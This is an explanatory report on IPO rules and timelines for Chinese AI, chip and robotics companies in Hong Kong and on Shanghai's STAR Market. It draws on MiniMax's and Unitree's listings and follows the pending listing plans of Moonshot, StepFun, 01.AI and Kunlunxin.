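Until July 2026, a company that qualified for an ordinary listing could not use Chapter 18C. It now can, and the exchange waives the investor test and the special risk warning on the prospectus cover for such companies. HKEX reasoned that passing an ordinary financial test is already strong evidence of a viable business. One respondent objected that a company choosing the specialist route should accept all of its obligations.

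MiniMax narrowly counted as Pre-Commercial. Its revenue in 2024, the latest audited year when it applied, was US$30.5 million, or about HK$238 million, 5% short of the threshold for a Commercial Company. Its 2025 revenue was US$79.0 million, well over twice the threshold, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It could have listed as a Commercial Company by waiting a few months for its 2025 accounts. It met the other tests easily, as research made up about 65% of its research, selling and administrative costs in 2024, and the offer valued the company at up to HK$50.4 billion.

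MiniMax's founders hold shares with ten votes each. At the time, the exchange allowed this only for companies worth at least HK$40 billion, or at least HK$10 billion with revenue of at least HK$1 billion. MiniMax had far too little revenue for the second option, but it qualified under the first because it would have been worth about HK$46 billion even at the lowest price in its offer price range. The July reforms cut the two minimum values to HK$20 billion and HK$6 billion, and the revenue requirement to HK$600 million.

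### Clearing the CSRC

Hong Kong has its own laws, currency and securities regulator, so mainland rules treat a listing there as an overseas one, like a listing in New York. Chambers' *Private Equity 2025* (2025) counted 195 companies that the CSRC had cleared to list overseas, including 121 in Hong Kong and 68 in the United States.

The CSRC's current rules took effect on 31 March 2023. A company must file with the CSRC within three working days of applying to the exchange. The CSRC then has 20 working days from receiving a complete filing to finish its review, not counting time spent answering questions. Clearance can take many months. The CSRC normally publishes the names of companies under review, but a company that has filed confidentially in Hong Kong can ask it to delay publication.

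The CSRC checks whether the company may lawfully list abroad and leaves the merits of the investment to Hong Kong. The rules bar listings that would endanger national security. They also bar companies that are under investigation for serious offences, have recent convictions for crimes such as bribery, or have a major dispute over who owns the controlling stake. The CSRC also asks about past share transfers, the people behind each shareholder, the handling of user data and limits on foreign investment.

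The procedure is formally a filing, but Gordon fairly called it an approval, because a company cannot list without it. Gordon also warned that it could be difficult for companies in strategic technologies. The national security test gives the CSRC and other ministries wide discretion over those companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether a long silence reflects a security concern or a company's incomplete answer about a shareholder.

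### What regulators required of red-chip companies in 2026

The 2023 rules allow red-chip listings, and the CSRC used to clear them regularly. In the Chambers count, 121 of the 195 companies had an offshore holding company, and 28 of those used a VIE.

In March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their structures before listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). The regulator did not announce a general ban. According to Macau Daily Times, it said that some of these companies had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks" and that only a "small number" had received the instruction.

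Lawyers and bankers described a much broader change. "Whether to dismantle the red-chip structure is no longer in question," Eugene Weng, a Shanghai lawyer, said in the Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle 'red-chip' structures*. He added that most banks and law firms were advising clients to unwind. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that has not been instructed to unwind could still get an instruction halfway through its application, so unwinding first is safer.

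Advisers also suggested motives that the CSRC had not given. ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* cited the difficulty of supervising the offshore part of a company, a wish to limit capital outflows from China, and a wish to discourage American funds from investing in strategic industries. These are informed guesses, though the first is close to the CSRC's own explanation.

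To unwind its offshore structure, a company has to move its shareholders from the offshore company to the mainland one. Each investor must agree to exchange its offshore shares for mainland ones or to sell them. The company then ends any control contracts, settles the tax, registers the foreign investors with the authorities and converts itself into a joint-stock company, which can issue H shares. The full process takes six to twelve months, according to Caixin Global. StepFun, a model developer, had begun it by April 2026, according to three sources cited in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, while Moonshot, which had about $2.2 billion of offshore investment to rearrange, was still considering it.

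The delay can be dangerous for a company whose investors have the right to sell their shares back if it doesn't list by an agreed date. Weng warned that such companies could face very large buybacks or even a change of control. The company has to renegotiate with the same investors whose consent it needs for the restructuring.

A company that is still unwinding its red-chip structure is therefore probably at least several months from a Hong Kong listing, even if it has already hired banks. MiniMax listed two months before the CSRC's statement, so its timetable is a poor guide for red-chip companies that applied later.

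### From hearing to first trade: MiniMax

MiniMax published its prospectus only after its hearing, which indicates that it had filed confidentially. It did not announce an application date at the time. The later steps took 23 days.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Passes the exchange's hearing | — |
| 21 December | Publishes the post-hearing pack | 4 |
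| 22 December | CSRC's notice of clearance appears | 1 |
| 31 December | Publishes the prospectus and opens the retail offer | 9 |
| 6 January 2026 | Applications close | 6 |
| 7 January | Deadline for setting the price | 1 |
| 8 January | Deadline for announcing allotments | 1 |
| 9 January | Trading starts | 1 |

The hearing date comes from Liu's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (2025), and the dates from 31 December onwards come from MiniMax's offering notice. At the hearing, the exchange's Listing Committee decides whether the company is suitable and whether any questions remain. The committee meets in private, but the result leaked almost at once. TMTPost reported it in *MiniMax Clears Hong Kong Listing Hearing* (2025), three days before the company published anything.

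A company that has passed its hearing is close to listing but doesn't yet have final approval. MiniMax's *Post Hearing Information Pack* stated that the exchange and the SFC could still "accept, return or reject" the application, and that there was "no assurance" the offering would proceed. The pack contained the company's accounts, risks and ownership, with the number of shares, the price and the dates blacked out. Any fundraising target in a news story at this stage therefore comes from another source.

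The CSRC probably cleared MiniMax before the company's hearing and published the decision afterwards, on 22 December. Young (2025), writing for the news site Bamboo Works, reported 22 December as the date of the clearance itself. But TMTPost had already reported the clearance as complete, and the exchange normally expects it before a hearing.

The CSRC notice also covered more shares than MiniMax's offering notice nine days later, about 33.6 million compared with 25.4 million. The difference almost exactly matches the extra shares MiniMax could issue under its two options to enlarge the sale. The share count in a CSRC notice is a maximum, so multiplying it by the offer price would have overstated the proceeds.

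Marketing to institutions started before the retail offer opened. Cornerstone investors commit to buying a fixed amount before an offering opens. Fourteen of them took about HK$2.7 billion of MiniMax's shares, according to *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025). That was nearly two thirds of the basic offering at the top price. The retail portion was initially 5%.

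Retail investors had to commit their money before they knew the price. The price range was HK$151 to HK$165, and the smallest application, for 20 shares, cost HK$3,333.28 including fees at the top of the range. Investors would get a refund if the final price was lower or their application failed. Because investors in Hong Kong must pay up front, unlike in Shanghai, reports of IPOs there often mention margin loans.

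An offering can still fail at this stage. According to MiniMax's pack, the offering lapses if the company and its banks do not agree on a price by the deadline. MiniMax's banks could also withdraw for certain reasons until 8 a.m. on 9 January, an hour before trading was due to start.

MiniMax's shares began trading under the name MINIMAX-WP, according to an HKEX notice. The "W" marks a company with unequal voting rights and the "P" a Pre-Commercial Company. By early April 2026 the exchange had accepted MiniMax as a Commercial Company and removed the "P", according to the filings listed in FinancialReports' *MiniMax Group Inc*.

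MiniMax's new status also shortened its lock-ups. Under Chapter 18C, founders of a Pre-Commercial Company cannot sell for 24 months after listing, and its experienced early investors cannot sell for 12. For a Commercial Company, the periods are 12 months for founders and six for those investors. MiniMax's early backers could therefore sell from July 2026 instead of January 2027, and its founders from January 2027 instead of January 2028.

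## How a company lists on Shanghai's STAR Market

The public can usually learn of a planned STAR Market listing earlier than one in Hong Kong, because tutoring leaves an official record before the company applies. The exchange then reviews the application and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) registers the offering, under the CSRC's 2023 rules for mainland IPOs, *首次公开发行股票注册管理办法*. Unitree took about fifteen months to complete the steps in the table.

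| Step | What becomes public | Unitree's dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Convert to a joint-stock company | A change in the company register | May 2025 |
| 2. Complete tutoring | A record with the local CSRC office | July to November 2025 |
| 3. Apply through a sponsor | A draft prospectus, once the exchange accepts the application | 20 March 2026 |
| 4. Answer the exchange's questions | The questions and answers | March to May |
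| 5. Pass the listing committee | An updated prospectus, then the committee's decision | 1 June |
| 6. Register with the CSRC | The registration decision | 2 July |
| 7. Set the price | A prospectus complete except for the price, then the price and all the bids | 31 July to 7 August |
| 8. Allot the shares | The success rate, the winning numbers and the final prospectus | 10 to 14 August |
| 9. Start trading | A live share price | 19 August |

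### Conversion and tutoring

Most Chinese start-ups are limited companies, which cannot sell shares to the public, so they must convert to joint-stock companies before listing. An applicant also needs at least three years of operations. If it converts at the book value of its existing assets, its years as a limited company count towards the three. Unitree, founded in 2016, could therefore apply within a year of converting.

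During tutoring, the sponsor checks the company's accounts, ownership and internal controls. It also teaches the directors, senior managers and main shareholders their duties under securities law. The company registers the tutoring with the local CSRC office, which inspects the sponsor's work at the end. Tutoring normally lasts at least three months. A company that doesn't apply to list within a year of passing the inspection has to repeat the process.

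### Application and review

When the exchange accepts an application, it publishes the draft prospectus with reports from the sponsor, lawyers and auditors. It then sends the company written questions and publishes both the questions and the answers. The company updates its draft before the listing committee meets. The cover of Unitree's version for the committee, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), stated that the document had no legal force for selling shares.

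Since the reforms of June 2025, technology companies have been able to go through a confidential pre-review if disclosing their technology or listing plans early could seriously harm them. The exchange examines the draft application and asks its questions in private, then publishes the correspondence if it later accepts a formal application.

Unitree used the pre-review. The committee approved its application 73 days after the exchange accepted it, a record pace according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). But the 73 days exclude the pre-review, which presumably took up part of the four months between the end of Unitree's tutoring and the exchange accepting its application. A company that has finished tutoring but has no public application may therefore already be in pre-review. The tutoring record is still public, and it would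 be the first official sign that a company such as DeepSeek was preparing to list.

Most unsuccessful applications end before the committee meets. The STAR Market had accepted 1,046 applications for review by 7 August 2026, according to weekly figures from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Of these, 301 ended before the committee stage. Another 22 ended at that stage, where 15 were rejected and seven withdrawn, and 28 ended at the CSRC, which formally refused only one. In total, about a third of the accepted applications had failed, but the CSRC had registered 623 of the 652 that passed the committee.

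The CSRC approved Unitree's registration on 2 July, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). A registration is valid for one year, during which the company chooses when to sell its shares. Unitree published its offering documents less than a month after the approval.

### The financial standards

An applicant chooses one of five standards, each with a minimum expected market value. The table uses the thresholds in the board's original listing rules, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则* (2019). The exchange's note on the latest revision, *《上海证券交易所科创板股票上市规则（2025年4月修订）》修订说明* (2025), deals mainly with company governance.

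| Standard | Minimum market value | Other financial tests |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion yuan | Profit in each of the last two years, totalling at least 50 million yuan; or profit in the last year and revenue of at least 100 million |
| Second | 1.5 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 200 million yuan in the last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| Third | 2 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year; operating cash flow of at least 100 million over three years |
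| Fourth | 3 billion yuan | Revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the last year |
| Fifth | 4 billion yuan | None |

Only the first standard requires a profit. The fifth is the only one open to companies with neither profit nor significant revenue. Those companies instead need a product with a large potential market, any necessary government approvals, and evidence of progress. A drug developer, for example, must have at least one main product approved for mid-stage clinical trials.

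Companies with unequal voting rights must meet higher minimums, either an expected market value of 10 billion yuan or one of 5 billion yuan with revenue of at least 500 million yuan. Unitree used the 10 billion yuan test even though it was profitable, because its founder, Wang Xingxing, has shares with extra votes. Before the IPO, Wang controlled 34.76% of the shares and 68.78% of the votes (郑, 2026, *宇树科技8月7日网上路演 定价与估值受关注*).

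Applicants must also show that they are technology companies. In the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *关于修改《科创属性评价指引（试行）》的决定（征求意见稿）* (2024), the regulator proposed four tests, which it adopted later that month:

- research spending of at least 5% of revenue over three years, or 80 million yuan in total
- at least 10% of staff in research
- at least seven invention patents used in the main business
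- annual revenue growth of 25% over three years, or revenue of 300 million yuan in the last year

Companies using the fifth standard are exempt from the revenue test. Software companies are exempt from the patent test but must spend at least 10% of revenue on research.

### The 2025 reforms and the 2026 rules for AI models

The June 2025 reforms also created the growth tier, a group within the STAR Market for companies that are not yet profitable. These companies must still meet one of the listing standards. New entrants stay in the tier until they pass the profit test in the first standard, and individual investors must sign an extra risk warning before buying their shares.

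The first three companies to list directly into the STAR Market's growth tier began trading on 28 October 2025 (潘 and 刘, 2025, *科创板科创成长层首批新注册企业上市*). Two developed drugs and one made semiconductor materials. By March 2026 the tier had 39 companies (张, 2026, *科创板公司去年净利润预计同比增长近三成*). Six of them, including the AI chip designer Cambricon, were expected to leave after publishing their annual reports.

Drug developers had been the main users of the fifth standard. The 2025 reforms opened it to AI, commercial spaceflight and other new fields, but did not specify what progress an AI company had to show. The exchange set this out in June 2026 in its guideline for developers of large AI models, the *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第10号*.

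A developer must have launched at least one model that customers use on a large scale. It can show this with the number of users or devices, recent use of the model, or download rankings on major AI sites. It must also show a technological lead, for example through its rankings in recognised model evaluations over the past year. The exchange looks for companies near the top of the industry with a clear plan to make money, and treats investment by experienced professional funds as an important factor.

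The guideline sets no minimum number of users and no required ranking, so the exchange has considerable discretion. It covers both general models and models for a single industry, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026). The change matters most to developers with little revenue, because a developer with annual revenue of 300 million yuan and a market value of 3 billion yuan could already apply under the fourth standard.

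Two other changes in June 2026 could help AI companies. The CSRC said it would support qualified Hong Kong-listed companies seeking mainland listings, AsiaOne reported. The exchange also proposed adding robots to the industries the STAR Market favours, in its *《上海证券交易所科创板企业发行上市申报及推荐暂行规定（征求意见稿）》修订说明*. Unitree did not need this change because its application had already passed the committee.

### How Unitree's price was set

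On 5 August, 367 institutional investors bid for Unitree's shares on behalf of 12,161 funds and other accounts, at prices from 15.20 to 154.88 yuan (Unitree, 2026). The sponsor, CITIC Securities, removed ineligible bidders and then the highest bids, which made up about 3% of demand. Unitree and CITIC Securities set the price at 150.80 yuan, slightly below the average of the remaining bids. Institutions that had bid below the set price could not buy shares.

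This system encourages similar bids. An institution gets no shares if its bid is below the final price or among the highest bids, which the sponsor removes, so its safest choice is to bid what it expects others to bid. About 91% of eligible accounts bid between 150.80 and 152.94 yuan. Bids this close together are weak evidence of what investors would pay in open trading. Two weeks later, the shares closed their first day at about 845 yuan.

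Fortune (2026) attributed large first-day gains in China to regulators, who tend to keep IPO valuations conservative to protect investors. Unitree's price did not look conservative by the usual measures. It was 35.89 times the company's 2025 sales per share, against an average of 19.74 for UBTech and Dobot, two robot makers listed in Hong Kong. It was also 219 times earnings, or 103 times without the one-off items that more than halved Unitree's 2025 profit.

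Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan and kept 5.92 billion after costs. It had planned to spend 4.2 billion on its projects, nearly half of that on AI models for robots.

### Who received the shares

Unitree divided the 40.45 million shares it offered among strategic investors, other institutions and retail investors. Strategic investors agree to buy before the price is known and accept long lock-ups. Because retail demand was high, Unitree then moved some of the other institutions' shares to retail investors.

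| Group | Initial shares | Final shares | Final portion of the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 8.09 million | 8.09 million | 20% |
| Other institutions | 25.89 million | 22.65 million | 56% |
| Retail investors | 6.47 million | 9.71 million | 24% |

The strategic investors included the national social security fund, Unitree's employees, DeepSeek, a Tencent affiliate, and investment arms of state-owned energy and telecoms companies. A subsidiary of the sponsor, CITIC Securities, had to buy 2% of the offering and hold it for two years, which gives the sponsor a reason not to set the price too high. Unitree wanted strategic investors that might buy its robots, help it reach customers or work with it on AI models.

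DeepSeek bought 933,399 shares in Unitree's IPO for about 141 million yuan, with a three-year lock-up. The purchase was 2.31% of the offering and gave DeepSeek about 0.23% of the company. The Straits Times' *Unitree IPO 5,526 times subscribed by retail investors* (2026) mistakenly called it a 2.31% stake.

### Who could enter the lottery

To trade on the STAR Market, an individual normally needs at least 500,000 yuan in their securities accounts and two years of trading experience, according to PwC's guide to the board, *科创板开启中国资本市场的新时代* (2023). To apply for shares in an IPO, the investor must also have held Shanghai-listed shares worth an average of at least 10,000 yuan over 20 trading days, under the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *上海市场首次公开发行股票网上发行实施细则* (2025).

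Every 5,000 yuan of those holdings gives an investor one lottery entry, for 500 shares. Unitree capped each application at 6,000 shares, or 12 entries (Unitree, 2026). Holdings of 60,000 yuan were enough to reach the cap, and investors could not get around it by using several accounts.

Investors entered the draw for Unitree's shares on 10 August. CITIC Securities drew the winning numbers the next day under a notary's supervision, and winners had until 12 August to pay 75,400 yuan for each set of 500 shares. Investors who on three occasions within twelve months fail to pay for shares they have won cannot enter draws for the next six months. CITIC Securities had to buy any shares that winners did not pay for. If investors had paid for less than 70% of the shares outside the strategic portion, Unitree would have halted the offering.

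Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Draws Massive Investor Interest* (2026) reported that some investors had set aside 1.5 million yuan to apply for the maximum. This was far more than they needed, because the shares would have cost about 905,000 yuan even if all 12 entries had won.

### Why two subscription figures appeared

Press reports described Unitree's retail portion as both "more than 8,000 times" and "5,526 times" subscribed, and both figures are correct. Retail investors applied for about 53.64 billion shares, 8,288 times the 6.47 million initially available to them.

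That level of demand triggered a clawback, as it had for CXMT. The offering terms in Unitree (2026) required the company to move 10% of the shares outside the strategic portion from institutions to retail investors if retail demand exceeded 100 times the retail portion. This added about 3.24 million shares, bringing the retail portion to 9.71 million. The 53.64 billion shares that retail investors had applied for were 5,526 times the enlarged portion.

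The higher subscription rate, before clawback, better measures demand relative to the original offer, while the lower rate, after clawback, better measures an applicant's chances. Comparisons between IPOs should use the same measure for both. Unitree's rate was about 34 times CXMT's before their clawbacks and about 26 times CXMT's afterwards.

### An applicant's odds

Unitree Robotics' lottery had 19,414 winning numbers among about 107 million entries, so each entry had about a 1 in 5,526 chance of winning. Gasgoo's *19,414 Winning Numbers, Unitree Robotics Announces Lottery Results* described this as roughly one success for every 5,500 applications, but most applicants had more than one entry.

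About 9.78 million accounts applied, with an average of 11 entries each out of a maximum of 12, so most applicants must have been at or close to the cap. The average applicant had about a 1 in 500 chance of winning, and someone with 12 entries had about a 1 in 460 chance.

With a win worth about 347,000 yuan at the first-day close, a maximum application had an average value of about 750 yuan.

### The August debut

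According to Liu and Zhang, Unitree was worth 444.9 billion yuan at its opening price on 19 August and 341.77 billion yuan (about $51 billion) at the close. Fortune (2026) reported about $66 billion the same day, which matches the opening price.

The shares fell about 19% on the second day and another 2% on the third, to roughly 670 yuan, still more than four times the offer price. STAR Market shares have no daily price limit for their first five trading days, according to *A股人形机器人第一股宇树科技中签结果公布* (2026). After that, they cannot rise or fall by more than 20% in a day.

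Only about 30 million shares, or 7.4% of the company, could be traded at the debut. Retail investors could sell all their shares immediately, while institutions that were not strategic investors had to keep 10% of theirs for six months. The first lock-ups for strategic investors end in August 2027.

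## Companies that had filed or were expected to list

On 31 August 2026, far more companies were waiting to list in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong than there were AI companies already trading. By late June, nearly 50 companies, including chip firms and robotics start-ups, had applied for IPOs in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Together they planned to raise at least 126.1 billion yuan, according to Reuters calculations published by AsiaOne. CXMT's original fundraising target was almost a quarter of that.

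The table covers the main AI, chip and robot companies that were still waiting to list, roughly in order of how far along they were in the process. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry. Where the last column gives a month, the company's status may have changed since then.

| Company | Exchange | Last confirmed step | Source of that step | Reported timing | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
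| Enflame | Shanghai | Took orders for its shares, September | DealStreetAsia | September 2026 | Probably trading; unconfirmed |
| XPHOR | Shanghai | Exchange began asking questions | CCPIT | — | Under review at last report |
| Deep Robotics | — | Applied, by June | The Star | — | Still planning its IPO at last report (August) |
| Kunlunxin | Hong Kong | Filed confidentially, 1 January | Baidu's notice to investors | — | Awaiting approval at last report (June) |
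| MiniMax (second listing) | Mainland | Began tutoring, May | CSRC record | — | In tutoring at last report (June) |
| Zhipu (second listing) | Shanghai | Announced a fundraising target, June | Company statement, in AsiaOne | — | Planned at last report (June) |
| Moonshot | Hong Kong | Asked shareholders to approve a listing, July | Unnamed sources, in Bloomberg | January 2027 at the earliest | Reported to have filed confidentially; expected in the first quarter of 2027 (October) |
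| StepFun | Hong Kong | Began unwinding its offshore structure, by April | Unnamed sources, in The Standard | — | Restructuring at last report (April) |
| 01.AI | Hong Kong | Stated its aim to list, July | Company statement | 2027 | Preparing at last report (July) |
| DeepSeek | Shanghai | — | Media reports, cited by Gordon | Second quarter of 2027 at the earliest | Raising private money at last report (October) |

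None of the reports used for the table describes a withdrawal, but a private company that has filed confidentially in Hong Kong could withdraw without public notice.

### Moonshot's July plan

Moonshot is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor, co-founded it in early 2023. Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company sent its investors a resolution in July 2026 asking them to approve a Hong Kong listing. The Chinese outlet PEdaily had reported the listing's possible timing a day earlier, on 18 July.

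Moonshot is a private company, so outsiders could not see the resolution, and its representatives did not respond to Bloomberg. The claim therefore depended entirely on Bloomberg's sources.

Moonshot had started considering a Hong Kong listing earlier in 2026 and had held talks with the banks China International Capital (CICC) and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg reported that preparations had begun before Moonshot released its new model, Kimi K3, on 17 July, and that the company judged the time right when its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June. The worldwide attention K3 attracted had made the IPO plan look like a reaction to the launch.

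Annual recurring revenue is the latest month's subscription and usage income multiplied by twelve. Companies calculate it themselves, and it is not audited. Moonshot's was $100 million in March, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026), and $200 million in April, according to Bloomberg. The June figure means that Moonshot took in about $25 million that month.

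For a company growing this fast, annual recurring revenue is far higher than the money it has earned. If Moonshot's monthly income never fell between January and June, it earned at most about $92 million in those six months. The Hong Kong exchange's Chapter 18C revenue test uses the latest audited year, not the June figure. For an application in September 2026, that year would normally be 2025.

Kimi K3 added to Moonshot's need for money. Two days after the launch, the company stopped selling subscriptions to new consumers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. By early September it was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model in return for a share of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's story.

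### Moonshot's funding and the $50 billion valuation

Moonshot raised money privately several times while it prepared to list. In May it raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE. In July it was finishing a round at a pre-money valuation of about $31.5 billion. By early September it had raised over $5.5 billion since its founding, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

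Reports from July to October cited a $50 billion valuation for Moonshot, but the figure referred to different things. In July, it was the highest pre-money valuation the company hoped to get in a final private round, with talks not due to start until August. In early September, it was the valuation in a round still under way. In October, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that a recent round had valued the company at around $50 billion, but did not specify whether this included the new money.

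The $50 billion valuation reported in July was a target that Moonshot had not yet reached. If the October report is right, Moonshot has since reached it, and its valuation rose by more than half in about three months. That was still below Zhipu's Hong Kong market value of $66 billion in early September.

### Moonshot's reported filing

At the start of August, a news report suggested that Moonshot could apply to list on the Hong Kong exchange that month. A person familiar with the matter called this untrue, according to TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The denial did not come from Moonshot, so it was no stronger evidence than the original report.

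A month later, on Wednesday 2 September, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed confidentially, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) dated the application to that week, which began on Monday 31 August. The source who denied an August filing was therefore right unless Moonshot filed on that Monday, but the denial did not mean that a filing was far off.

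Moonshot's status on the reference date also depends on the exact day it filed. It had asked its shareholders for approval well before 31 August, but it may have filed on that day or either of the next two. The table therefore lists the July resolution as its last confirmed step and treats the filing as a later report.

The evidence for the filing is fairly good, given that outsiders cannot check it. China Money Network summarised a story that credits LatePost with the first report but also cites its own anonymous sources, so at least two newsrooms appear to have confirmed the filing separately. Moonshot did not respond to questions.

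By September, Moonshot was working with Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank. China Money Network reported that it hoped to raise $3 billion. A day later, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, gave the figure as $5 billion. Kitson's October article gave $5 billion as the most Moonshot might seek. At a $50 billion valuation, these amounts would equal 6% and 10% of the company. Even $3 billion would be more than twice what Zhipu and MiniMax together raised in their January IPOs.

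### Moonshot's restructuring

Moonshot had to replace its offshore holding company with a mainland one before it could file. In April 2026 it was still deciding whether to restructure. In July, Bloomberg reported that the restructuring had begun, but three days later TechNode said Moonshot was still preparing for it. By early September, according to The Information, Moonshot had gone through the restructuring.

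The whole restructuring therefore seems to have taken about five months at most, less than the six to twelve months Caixin Global gave for such changes. Moonshot may have started before the April report or applied with some steps unfinished, and its prospectus should show which.

Not every company with an offshore parent has had to restructure. Qi (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*, that Momenta, a self-driving technology developer with an offshore parent, had received clearance. The clearance supports the CSRC's claim that it had not imposed a general ban. Momenta is not in the table because it was probably the self-driving company that listed in Hong Kong in early July.

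### How Moonshot's timing moved

The table shows what each report implied about Moonshot's first trading day.

| Date of report | Claim | First trading day implied |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Could list "in as early as six months" | Mid-January 2027 or later |
| 22 July | Could seek a listing within six months | By late January 2027 |
| 3 August | Would not apply in August | — |
| 3 September | Applied confidentially that week | Dependent on regulators |
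| 6–7 October | Expected to list in the first quarter of 2027 | January to March 2027 |

Whether the listing slipped depends on which July wording is used. "Within six months" sets a deadline of late January, which a March listing would miss by about two months. "In as early as six months" sets only an earliest date, which a March listing would satisfy. The first wording was more common in headlines. For example, Stanciuc (2026) is titled *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, although its summary has "in as soon as six months". The October reports are therefore weak evidence of a delay.

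The three October reports may also rest on a single Bloomberg story, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Al Bayan's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026) carried Bloomberg's byline. Kitson's article and Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO after $50 billion valuation* (2026) appeared within a day of it and gave the same valuation and much the same timing.

Moonshot could list in the first quarter even if it has no listing document on the exchange's website in early December. MiniMax published its first listing document only 19 days before it started trading, and on the same timetable Moonshot's could appear as late as March.

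Two reports in September made Moonshot's plan less certain. According to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026), the company was exploring a listing in Shanghai as well as Hong Kong because it needed cash and was worried about Hong Kong's long queue. The October reports mentioned only Hong Kong.

On 10 September Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a report alleging that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been sending sensitive user data to Claude. China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, covered the same investigation but relied on The Information, so it does not independently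 confirm the account.

The investigation could delay Moonshot's listing even if it ends without a penalty. The CSRC asks applicants how they handle user data, and its rules bar companies under investigation for serious offences. It is not clear that this investigation would fall under that rule, but the CSRC would still have a good reason to wait for the result. Kitson warned that both the timetable and the fundraising target could change.

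### 01.AI

01.AI was further from a listing than Moonshot, but its plan had a named source. In July 2026 the company said it was aiming for a Hong Kong IPO in 2027, according to *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (Chang, 2026). This is good evidence that 01.AI wanted to list but much weaker evidence of the date, because the company had not announced an application.

Lee Kai-fu, who once ran Google's business in Greater China, founded 01.AI to develop its own AI models. According to *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026), he stopped competing to build the most advanced models after DeepSeek's success. The company now takes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and trains them further for particular uses. It sells them to businesses along with data software and tools that help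 managers make decisions. About half of its business is outside China.

The change makes 01.AI a poor comparison for Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, although the press often groups them together. 01.AI no longer pays to train the largest models, but other software companies can download the open-weight models it uses, so its value depends more on its software and customers than on a technical lead in AI. A lower research budget could also make it harder to list under Chapter 18C, which requires even companies with substantial revenue to spend at least 15% of their operating costs on research.

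Like Moonshot, 01.AI has an offshore holding structure to rearrange. Chang wrote that it was aiming to list "after restructuring" this structure, which could mean the work was already finished or still had to be done. If 01.AI started in July 2026 and took the usual six to twelve months, it would finish between January and July 2027. Review would take several more months, so a listing in the second half of 2027 would be more realistic than one early in the year.

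### StepFun

StepFun, another model developer, had begun unwinding its offshore structure by April 2026. At the usual pace, it would finish between October 2026 and April 2027. In April, Moonshot had not yet decided to restructure, but it reportedly filed by early September, so StepFun could also have been ready to file by then.

The April report shows that StepFun was preparing to list, but not whether it later applied. This is hard to establish from outside, because the company could have filed confidentially and has no listed parent that would have to disclose its plans.

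In October, Simon Yuan, Citi's head of China investment banking, told Reuters that he expected attention in Hong Kong to shift in 2027 from hardware to AI models and applications, The Express Tribune reported. Yuan works with Chinese companies, so he has an interest in a busy market. He also warned that a downturn in American AI shares would affect Hong Kong.

### Kunlunxin

Kunlunxin, Baidu's AI chip business, filed in Hong Kong on 1 January 2026. Almost six months later it was still waiting for regulatory approval, according to AsiaOne, which put the planned listing at $2 billion. That would be nearly three times what Biren, another AI chip designer, raised there in January. AsiaOne did not specify whether the Hong Kong exchange or the CSRC was holding up the approval.

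Kunlunxin's application would normally have expired at the start of July, several weeks before HKEX extended the validity period. On the reference date, it may therefore have had either a renewed application or a lapsed one that it could still renew.

Baidu has confirmed Kunlunxin's Hong Kong filing. Kunlunxin was also planning a smaller listing on the mainland, according to one unnamed person who was not authorised to speak to the media. Baidu and Kunlunxin did not respond to requests for comment.

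### Enflame and YMTC

Enflame was the company in the table closest to trading. Once it had taken online orders in September, it only had to allot the shares and collect payment before trading could begin. Unitree started trading nine days after it took orders, and at a similar pace Enflame would have started in September or early October. The exchange's price page would show whether it did.

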